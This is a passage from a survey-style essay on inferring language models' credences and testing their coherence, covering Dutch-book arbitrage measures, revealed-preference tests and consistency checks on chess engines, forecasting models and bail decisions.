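| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 80 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 15 | 65 |

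A risk-averse or risk-neutral agent buys more "ill" tickets than "healthy" ones only if the "ill" tickets are cheap relative to its credence in illness. The model does this in the first round, so its credence in illness must be at least 0.40. In the second round it buys more "healthy" tickets, which requires a credence in illness of at most 0.30, so no single credence fits both rounds.

Echenique and Saito's condition generalises this reasoning. It applies to every list of comparisons between a larger and a smaller holding in which each state and each round appears as often among the larger holdings as among the smaller ones. Each comparison gives a ratio, the price of the larger holding divided by the price of the smaller one, and the product of the ratios in a list must not exceed 1. Here the comparisons of 80 with 30 and of 65 with 15 give (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.70 / 0.30), or about 1.56,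 so the model fails the test. If the condition holds, some set of credences and some utility function that isn't risk-seeking explain all the choices, so no other test of the same data could rule out such an explanation.

Andrews also proposes a measure of how badly a model fails. It multiplies the larger holding in each comparison by a factor e between 0 and 1, and drops the comparison if the result is no longer larger. The penalty is 1 minus the highest e at which the remaining comparisons pass. In the example, the violation disappears at e = 30 / 80 = 0.375, so the penalty is 0.625. If the model had bought nearly equal numbers of both tickets in each round, the penalty would have been close to 0. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model's choices.

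Passing the test would leave the model's credences uncertain in two ways. A finite set of choices usually fits a range of credences. More seriously, the test assumes that money is worth the same in every state. A model with a credence of 0.2 and k = 4 would pass, but the test would infer a credence of about 0.5. Another version by Echenique and Saito allows utility to depend on the state, but passing it constrains the credences even less. Failing does not always indicate a fault either, since the test also rejects agents that prefer known risks to unknown ones.

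### Estimating values from stated probabilities

An observer who knows a model's credences can infer its values from its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat a model's stated probabilities as its credences and estimate how it weighs different mistakes. They gave four models released in 2025 cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. Each model stated the probability of a condition in one context and, in a separate context, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

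If p is the stated probability, diagnosing the condition has an expected loss of (1 − p) × the loss from a false positive, and ruling it out has an expected loss of p × the loss from a false negative. Deferring has a fixed loss. The researchers used a logit model, in which each act's probability is proportional to e raised to minus its expected loss, and found the losses that make the actual choices most likely. Only the ratios between the losses are meaningful.

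The estimated costs predicted between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions. When the researchers instead asked the models which costs they would use, the answers predicted only 24% to 60%. The estimates had an advantage because they were fitted to the decisions, and some models deferred so often that a very low cost of deferral would explain most of their decisions. Still, the gap is large enough that asking a model about its values seems a poor substitute for inferring them from its choices.

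The estimated cost ratios depend on the stated probabilities. When Yamin and colleagues added random errors that shifted these probabilities by about 10% on average, the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. A systematic error would matter much more. If a model always stated odds four times as high as the odds it acted on, the estimated ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs would be roughly a quarter of the true one. Their sufficiency test checks whether decisions contain information about a patient that the stated probability lacks. It could not detect this error, because multiplying the odds by a fixed factor loses no information.

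The study also tested whether prompts can set a model's values and beliefs separately. When a prompt specified the costs to use, the estimated costs usually moved in the right direction, but many missed the target and a minority moved away from it. Telling a model to adopt certain payoffs therefore does not guarantee that k is 1. When a prompt instead supplied the correct probability of illness, the models also behaved as if deferring had become more costly. The benefit predicted from better beliefs alone correlated weakly and negatively with the actual benefit (−0.26), whereas a prediction that also used the new estimated costs correlated much better (0.75). This is a problem for measuring k by stipulating a probability, since the stipulation may change the model's values.

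### Recovering predictions from assigned goals

An observer can also give an agent a goal and infer the agent's predictions from how it pursues that goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this works for any agent that is good enough at achieving a sufficiently varied set of goals.

Suppose that restarting a frozen server succeeds with probability 0.2. An observer tells an agent to restart the server on 20 occasions when it freezes, and to commit beforehand to one of two goals: at most r restarts succeed, or more than r do. The chance of at most 3 successes is 41%, and of at most 4 is 63%. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching its goal will therefore commit to "more than r" when r is 3 and to "at most r" when r is 4. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability of success is about 4 / 20 = 0.2. The agent never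 has to state a probability, and its attitude to money doesn't matter.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state, does not choose at random, and achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the observer can then estimate it with an error of at most

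√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.2, goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

Language models usually choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, with a somewhat larger error, if δ is below one half. An agent that only had to do half as well as the best possible one could toss a coin to decide which goal to commit to, and we could infer nothing from its choices.

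The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, so it recovers the true probabilities and does not cover an agent that acts sensibly on false beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that if the agent is nearly optimal by its own predictions, the same procedure recovers those predictions with the same error bound. This second version is the relevant one for credences, but it assumes that the agent has predictions and acts on them. Both versions also need goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that choices among goals that concern only the next state need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The procedure therefore works better for servers that freeze repeatedly than for a single patient who is either ill or not.

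Predictions recovered in this way could help to interpret decisions for which nobody has assigned a goal. If the assistant that installed the failed update had a recovered credence of 0.4 that the update would fail, and it was minimising expected loss and counted postponement as a loss of 10, it must have counted a failure as a loss of less than 25.

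## Dutch books as a measure of incoherence

Unlike inferring a credence from choices, checking whether stated probabilities are coherent requires no assumptions about what the agent wants. An observer can treat the probabilities as prices and calculate whether someone could guarantee a profit by betting at those prices. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the size of that profit to compare the coherence of 15 language models.

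### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose an agent states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for a finite number of events. Together the events distinguish a finite number of possible outcomes, and each outcome settles which of the events occur. As in de Finetti's betting method, the agent will buy or sell any amount of a ticket on each event at the stated probability. De Finetti proved that two conditions are equivalent:

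- No Dutch book exists at the agent's prices.
- The probabilities are coherent, which means that some probability distribution over the outcomes gives every event its stated probability.

Coherence protects an agent from sure losses. If such a distribution exists, each ticket costs exactly its expected payout under that distribution, so any combination of bets has an expected profit of 0. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected profit. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved this half of the theorem in 1955. Hájek stresses in *Dutch Book Arguments* that without it, the other half would give no reason to be coherent, since coherent agents might be just as exposed to sure losses.

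*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) proves the other half with a geometric argument that goes back to de Finetti. Assistant D, one of the four imaginary assistants that forecast software updates, sometimes gave failure a probability of 0.2 and success a probability of 1. The point (0.2, 1) on a plane represents these answers. If the update fails, the outcome is (1, 0), and if it succeeds, the outcome is (0, 1). The coherent answers are the weighted averages of these two outcomes, which form the line segment between them. D's point is off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.1, 0.9).

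The gaps between D's answers and the nearest coherent ones, 0.1 and 0.1, give the sizes of the bets to offer. If D buys a tenth of each ticket, it pays 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12 and gets back 0.1 whatever happens. The same method works for any number of events. Let q be the coherent point nearest to the agent's point p. The direction from q to p never forms an acute angle with the direction from q to an outcome, since otherwise a small step from q towards that outcome would reach a coherent point nearer to p. So an agent who buys tickets in the amounts given by p − q, and sells them where the difference is negative, loses at least the squared distance from p to q in every outcome. For D this is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

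D would also have been more accurate at the nearest coherent point, (0.1, 0.9), whether the update succeeded or failed. If the update succeeds, the squared errors add up to 0.04 for D and 0.02 for the coherent point. If it fails, the totals are 1.64 and 1.62. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) presents a general version of this result, by Predd and colleagues, that covers every continuous scoring rule under which a forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by reporting its true credence.

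### Finding the best Dutch book

A bettor who doubles every stake doubles the guaranteed profit, so the profit measures incoherence only if something limits the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total number of tickets bought and sold to 1. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i, with a negative number for a sale, and let wᵢ be 1 in outcomes where event i occurs and 0 in the others. The bettor looks for the stakes that give the largest t such that

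b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ) ≥ t in every outcome

|b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and the constraints are all linear, and standard software solves it quickly. The largest t is the arbitrage profit, which is 0 exactly when the probabilities are coherent. Against D, the bettor sells half of each ticket, receives 0.6 and pays out 0.5, for a profit of 0.1.

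D's answers were also 0.1 away from the nearest coherent ones. The arbitrage profit always equals the largest gap between a stated probability and its counterpart in the nearest coherent set, where "nearest" means that this largest gap is as small as possible. The profit cannot exceed this gap. If the agent's prices were the nearest coherent probabilities, the bettor's expected profit under the corresponding distribution would be zero. Under that same distribution, the expected profit at the agent's actual prices therefore comes entirely from the differences between the two sets of prices. With a total stake of 1, it cannot exceed the largest difference, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed an expected one.

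The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the bettor can always reach this limit. In a game where the bettor chooses stakes and an opponent chooses a distribution over the outcomes, the theorem implies that the bettor does equally well whether it moves first or second. If it moves second, it can put its whole stake on the event with the largest gap, so the opponent's best choice is the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible.

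Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with forecasts of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In separate sessions, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return is between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011. Equivalently, the three answers would agree if the first two were about 0.011 higher and the third about 0.011 lower.

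The choice of measure affects how bad a violation looks. If a model's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to 1.0334, the profit would be about 0.017, since the same discrepancy would be spread over two answers instead of three. Only the largest gap counts, so a model with one bad answer can score the same as one with many. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several alternatives. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the sure loss by the amount the bookie or the gambler has to set aside for the bets. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares measures based on Dutch books with measures based on distance, and favours a matching pair, one of each kind. Hess and Levine add up the gaps for all the events, and other researchers who test language models use a logarithmic version of arbitrage.

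### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The models gave a probability for each event to four decimal places, and each question went to a fresh session with no access to the other answers. The study used 365,100 queries across all variations.

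Most of these went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six, so the worked example above is among the worst cases. Rounding to four decimal places could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

GPT-OSS-120B was nevertheless the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of much newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. On an average stock-day, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

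Part of this contrast comes from how the two quantities are calculated. Stock returns are so unpredictable that a forecaster who knew the exact chances would still have a large error. If returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that forecaster's average Brier score on the 14 events would be about 0.205. The Brier score also squares errors, so a probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to it on average, whereas arbitrage profit rises in direct proportion to the gaps. But arbitrage profit also separated the models more reliably. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in arbitrage profit by more than sampling error could easily explain, while only 32 differed that clearly in Brier score.

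The models that were more coherent also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some connection is inevitable, because moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent point always reduces its squared error. For Mistral Small 3.2, a typical gap of 0.2 on at least one of 14 events implies that incoherence alone added at least 0.003 to its average Brier score. The best and worst models' scores differ by 0.019, so the rest of the correlation probably reflects something else, such as general forecasting skill. Training data from after the forecast dates may also have affected the accuracy scores of most of the other models. That doesn't undermine their coherence scores, because a model that had memorised the actual returns would be perfectly coherent.

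### Linked questions and stray remarks

Questions that link several stocks or days produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and added questions about both, such as how likely both were to fall sharply, the mean arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024. But adding questions can never lower this profit, because a bettor can ignore the new ones, so a fairer comparison keeps the number of questions the same.

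In that comparison, each set had four questions about one stock's ranges and four about both stocks. In the linked sets, the four joint events paired one range of the first stock with every possible range of the second, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of the first stock's range. In the other sets, the joint events were spread out so that they did not complete any such sum. The linked sets had a mean profit about 0.001 higher in the test with two stocks and about 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days. These differences are about half the model's baseline incoherence, or equal to it.

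The wording of the prompt had larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven remarks from the person requesting the forecast. Most of these remarks, including one about having drunk coffee that morning, increased incoherence significantly. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a remark in which the person admitted not knowing the answer but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some remarks increased the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

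Anchoring could explain an effect of that size, but it does not explain the effect of the coffee. Suppose a model moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. An event at 0.2 then rises to 0.25 and its complement falls from 0.8 to 0.79, so the two add up to 1.04, which allows a profit of 0.02. A model could reasonably treat someone's optimism as weak evidence about the stock, but that evidence should make a rise more likely and a fall less likely by the same amount.

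Useful information did not always improve coherence. Coherence improved when the prompt stated how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range, but got much worse when the prompt told the model to count them itself, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgment. Adding a news headline about the company also made coherence much worse. Perhaps the model adjusts its estimates differently in each session when it has more to interpret, though the study did not test this.

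GPT-OSS-120B mostly repeated the same incompatible answers, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence. 95% of its answers were identical in all five sessions, and averaging answers from up to five sessions reduced the calculated profit only modestly. All these experiments with prompts used this one model and forecasts of stock returns, so results may differ for other models and subjects.

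Incoherence almost disappeared when the model received all 14 questions in one prompt, and what remained was about the size of the rounding error. This is probably because all 14 answers follow from the probabilities of four ranges. A model given every question can choose four probabilities that add up to 1 and obtain the other ten by addition. In separate sessions, it has to estimate the chance of a return between −1 and 1 without access to its answers for the two halves of that range. Results for pairs of questions support this explanation. Asking about an event together with its complement reduced incoherence, whereas asking about two events without such a simple relation increased it.

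The model can therefore produce a coherent set of probabilities when its context shows how the questions are related. This is weaker evidence of a stable set of credences than coherence across separate sessions would be, because a model with its earlier answers in context can generate new ones to match. Chatbot users also usually ask one question at a time, in sessions that share no context.

### What a coherent set of answers establishes

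By de Finetti's theorem, a set of answers allows a Dutch book if and only if it violates the probability axioms, so the linear program checks everything the axioms require of those answers. Researchers can run the test before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar found mean profits of 0.007 to 0.008 for questions about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and Andrews proposes using the profit as a penalty in training.

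However, the test can only detect incoherence among the events it asks about, so a model that is coherent on 14 events may become incoherent when asked about a fifteenth.

A set of answers can also be coherent but absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's answers are the point that represents one particular outcome, and the coherent set contains every such point. In practice, a bettor can take the forecaster's money by buying tickets against the 150% rise for nothing, but this is not a Dutch book because the bettor makes no profit if the forecaster is right. The bettor also needs to know something about the stock market to exploit this forecaster, but needs only arithmetic to exploit assistant D.

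### Imprudent bets or defective beliefs

Nobody placed the bets in Andrews and Sarkar's study, so no model lost anything. Even for people who could lose money, philosophers have long disagreed about what the possibility of a Dutch book shows. On the simplest account, incoherence is irrational because it exposes a person to certain loss. But the person can refuse to bet, and may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. Hájek compares the argument to advising people to avoid Venice because they could die painfully there.

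Hájek also notes that the same prices could guarantee an incoherent agent a gain. If D sold both tickets at its own prices instead of buying them, it would receive 1.2 and pay out 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls this the "Czech Book" argument and describes Hájek's answer, which assumes that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent agents can then also be certain of a gain, for example when someone sells them both tickets for 0.9, so incoherent agents have no special advantage in this respect. It still seems odd to make the rationality of a belief depend on who might offer a bet.

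Ramsey suggested a better interpretation. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed this into the view that a Dutch book merely illustrates an inconsistency in how the agent values the same thing under different descriptions. D, for example, would pay 1.2 for its two tickets, although together they are worth exactly 1 in every outcome. On this view, the agent is inconsistent whether or not anyone ever offers the bets.

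This interpretation assumes the package principle, which says that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. Hájek describes a man who is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but whose wife hates his betting on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, he would pay less for a bet on her mood. Such cases are a serious problem for a claim about all rational agents, but they matter less for a test of stock forecasts, where placing one imaginary bet doesn't change the value of another.

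A deeper objection is that inconsistent valuations are a fault in preferences, whereas incoherence is supposed to be a fault in beliefs. David Christensen argues in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) that someone who is more confident in P than in "P or Q" is making a mistake even if they have no preferences at all. He proposes instead that a credence sanctions certain bets as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the person is inclined to accept them. If a set of credences sanctions bets that together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the credences themselves.

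The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credences cannot sanction a bet without some assumption about what the agent values. Christensen later restricted the argument to agents who care only about money, but then the Dutch book reveals a fault in the combination of their beliefs and preferences, which does not show that the same beliefs would be defective in an agent with other preferences. The entry also reports Brian Hedden's objection that the argument assumes part of its conclusion. To calculate that a ticket on failure is worth 0.2 to D, one weights the payout by 0.2 and the absence of a payout by 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, but D's credence in success is 1. The usual formula for expected value assumes that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, so it is unclear what D should pay for the ticket. An agent can also be open to a sure loss merely because it doubts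 a theorem it cannot prove.

The argument from accuracy avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on bets or preferences. Different credences would have been closer to the truth whatever happened, and D could have worked this out without knowing anything about the update. That looks like a fault in D's beliefs, if squared error or a similar score is the right measure of closeness to the truth. This criticism also suits a language model better, since a model has no money to lose but does give people probabilities they rely on.

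Neither argument shows that a model acts on the probabilities it states. An assistant that always bases its decisions about updates on its probability of failure will decide consistently, even if the probability it gives for success contradicts that number.

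## Consistency checks on models that outperform people

Evaluators usually grade an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, which is hard when the system is better at the task than anyone who could supply those answers. Game results can show that a chess program beats every human player, but not which of its moves were mistakes. Andrews and Sarkar could find fault with forecasts without knowing how stocks would perform, because logic alone rules out some sets of probabilities. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed extending this kind of test to any answers that nobody can grade, including chess evaluations and legal judgments.

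### Testing without an answer key

A tester looks for questions x₁, …, xₙ that stand in a relation P, which a person can verify. P implies that the true answers stand in a relation Q, even if nobody knows the answers. If the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage therefore made a mistake, regardless of how Argentina played.

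A forecast is wrong if it differs from the true probability, which can be understood as either the event's objective chance or the probability that the evidence supports. Differing from the outcome is not enough, because every probability strictly between 0 and 1 does. Objective chances and evidential probabilities both obey the probability axioms, so whichever standard is used, at least one forecast in an incoherent set must be wrong.

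A violation does not show which answer is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5% at 0.50. The nearest consistent answer is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse. The total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025, as the theorem about coherent points guarantees, but someone who needed only the first forecast is worse off.

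Software engineers have used a similar method, metamorphic testing, since 1998. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes it as a way around the "oracle problem", the lack of any procedure for telling whether a program's output is correct. Fluri and colleagues were interested in answers beyond human knowledge, whereas most earlier work on machine learning dealt with answers that people could check with enough effort.

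"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" mostly used relations that have no exceptions, so that every violation would be an error, although such relations catch fewer errors. One violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but proving it consistent would require checking every possible input, which is infeasible for most relations.

### Rotated boards and forced moves

Chess was the one case study with a system that was clearly superhuman in 2023. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. It scores each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. Fluri and colleagues tested it with four relations:

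- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the expected result.
- **Recommended moves.** The score assumes the best play by both sides, so playing the engine's own best move should leave it almost unchanged.
- **Position mirroring.** Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White should leave the score the same for whoever is to move.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, direction does not matter in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board should not affect the score.

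The first three checks used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them at random for the fourth check. For each one, they recorded the largest difference in score across seven rotations and reflections. Leela searched 400 nodes, or positions in its search tree, for each evaluation. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

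| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Small differences mean little, especially for recommended moves, where uncertainty falls slightly as the game goes on, but the large ones are blunders. In about 40 of the 200,000 positions (0.02%), rotating the board changed Leela's score by more than 0.75, on a scale where a difference of 1 separates a draw from a certain win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

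Mirroring produced hardly any failures, but this may be due more to Leela's design than to its understanding of chess. The engine always scores a position from the perspective of the player to move, so its network probably receives almost the same input for the original and mirrored positions.

More search made Leela more consistent, though slowly. Searching eight times as many nodes reduced failures on recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the discrepancy. Engines of equal playing strength also differed in consistency. The researchers adjusted two versions of another engine, Stockfish, to play as well as Leela. The version with a handcrafted scoring function had fewer large discrepancies than the version with a neural network, apparently because it searched many more positions to reach the same strength.

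Testing random positions also made Leela look too consistent. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that started from random boards, kept those whose scores changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, 0.01% of 50,000 random boards had a discrepancy above 0.75, compared with 0.09% of 50,000 boards from the algorithm. This ninefold increase is imprecise because only about five random boards had such a discrepancy. But two further runs of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08%, so it clearly found more of the worst errors, though fewer small ones.

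### Forecasts and legal judgments in 2023

The other two case studies used models that were no better than people, as stand-ins for future systems. For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They wrote 380 sets of questions to test four consistency relations, asked each question several times and took the median answer.

In the negation check, the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to 1. In the paraphrasing check, four wordings of a question had to get the same answer. In the monotonicity check, the models predicted quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, for each of five years between 2025 and 2040. The last check used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those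 above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except the last, Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complex checks might keep exposing errors as models improve. But the scoring explains some of the contrast. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while in the negation check the sum of the two probabilities had to differ from 1 by 0.2.

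Some violations gave no information about the model's credence in the event. GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation failures came from misreading the word "not", or from working out the right probability and then reporting it for the opposite question. Random variation was a smaller factor. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered the same question four times with identical wording, 6% of the sets of answers had a strong violation, compared with about 30% when the question was paraphrased.

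They also told the models to write down the opposite question first and consider both. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while its paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise amounts to only about five sets of questions, and at a higher temperature the same instruction reduced paraphrasing violations. These results suggest that reducing one kind of inconsistency did not reliably reduce the others.

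In the legal study, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real US criminal records. The researchers made ten variants of each suspect, five with a slightly worse record and five with a slightly better one. In 78 cases (5%), the decision moved the wrong way, for example from refusing bail to granting it after the researchers had added a crime. Complete reversals between yes and no were rarer, at 0.1% to 0.6%. The researchers preferred asking about bail to asking whether a suspect would reoffend, because an extra conviction might conceivably make reoffending less likely. They found similar inconsistencies with both questions. The bail check therefore relies on both logic and the fairness principle that a worse record should never help a suspect.

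The human-rights study used a much smaller model, a classifier that predicted from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the predicted probability was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions.

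### When the forecasters are as good as the experts

In 2023 a good human forecaster could have corrected many of GPT-4's predictions, but review by a good forecaster is no longer a dependable way to find a model's errors. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

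*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the institute's own benchmark, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the question, but it reasonably points out that contest questions resolve quickly and therefore support limited conclusions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) adds that the best results usually come from specialised systems, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

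Consistency checks apply to individual forecasts and give a result immediately. Average accuracy can still be measured once forecasts resolve, much as chess engines can still be judged by their game results, but this doesn't help someone who has to act today on a forecast for 2035. It also doesn't show whether a particular forecast of 70% was sound, since the event could easily have gone either way.

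Consistency checks also still detect many inconsistencies. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, with access to web search. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and had another model write related ones. When they split the possible outcomes into three or more options, exactly one of which had to occur, the sum of the model's probabilities differed from 1 by about 0.47 (root mean square). For an event and its opposite, the figure was 0.22. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%". GPT-5.1 could understand this and still give inconsistent probabilities, because it answered each question separately.

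Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by 76% for opposites but by only 21% for the larger sets of options. If the runs were independent, averaging should remove 90% of the random error, so randomness accounted for about 85% of the squared error for opposites and less than a quarter for the larger sets. A single inconsistent pair of answers from such a system may therefore be due to chance, while inconsistent answers across a larger set of options are more likely to recur.

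Paleka and colleagues expanded the forecasting part of the scheme into ten checks, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied them to a small model before and after training on forecasting questions. One measure of violations fell by 75% for questions about two events occurring together and by 67% for questions where one event implies another, but the model became less consistent on questions and their negations.

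### Errors that the checks miss

A model can satisfy every relation that a consistency check tests and still be wrong. A chess engine that undervalued knights equally in every position would give a board and its rotation the same score, so it would pass. GPT-3.5-turbo may have been more consistent about bail than about forecasts only because each suspect's record had few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule, even an unjust one. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 its own conflicting forecasts, listed the relations between them and told it to make the forecasts consistent. The new forecasts satisfied every relation, but their squared error was 4% higher than before.

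A person also has to recognise the relation, which is harder in ordinary language than on a chessboard. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on three language models and recorded a failure in 18% of the tests. When they examined 937 of the failures by hand, only about 60% were real. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases manually, yet one of their published examples pairs a question about whether a war between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths with one about whether it will cause at least 100 "casualties". Since casualties usually include the wounded, a careful forecaster should give the second question a higher probability, and the check would count the difference as an error.

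Having models do the work helps with the volume but leaves part of the problem unsolved. Yuan and colleagues had a model screen the generated questions, then reviewed 150 of the approved groups themselves and found no mistakes. People can do this kind of audit for questions about elections and share prices, but not in a field where only the AI system can tell that two questions are equivalent.

Two forecasts may violate a valid relation between their questions even if each is what the model's evidence supported. For example, a model that searches the web separately for each question may find an encouraging article the first time and a discouraging one the second. The inconsistent forecasts are still a poor guide for a decision, but they do not show that the model reasoned badly or held incoherent credences in either session.

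Fluri and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with forecasts that influence the events they predict. Suppose that publishing a 90% forecast of a bank run would frighten customers into withdrawing their money, while a 5% forecast would reassure them. Either forecast would be accurate once published. One session could therefore answer 90% and another 5% without either being wrong, because the question lacks the single correct answer that the check relies on.

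The last weakness is the choice of inputs. Leela had no mirroring discrepancy above 0.75 in 400,000 positions. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below about 1 in 130,000 for positions drawn from the same kind of games, but this puts no limit on the rate among positions that an opponent has picked to cause trouble. The genetic algorithm and the reworded legal facts both show that the two rates can differ greatly. For a system that strangers can query at will, such as a public chatbot or an automated bail adviser, the rate on chosen inputs seems more important.

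### Inconsistency as a sign of lying

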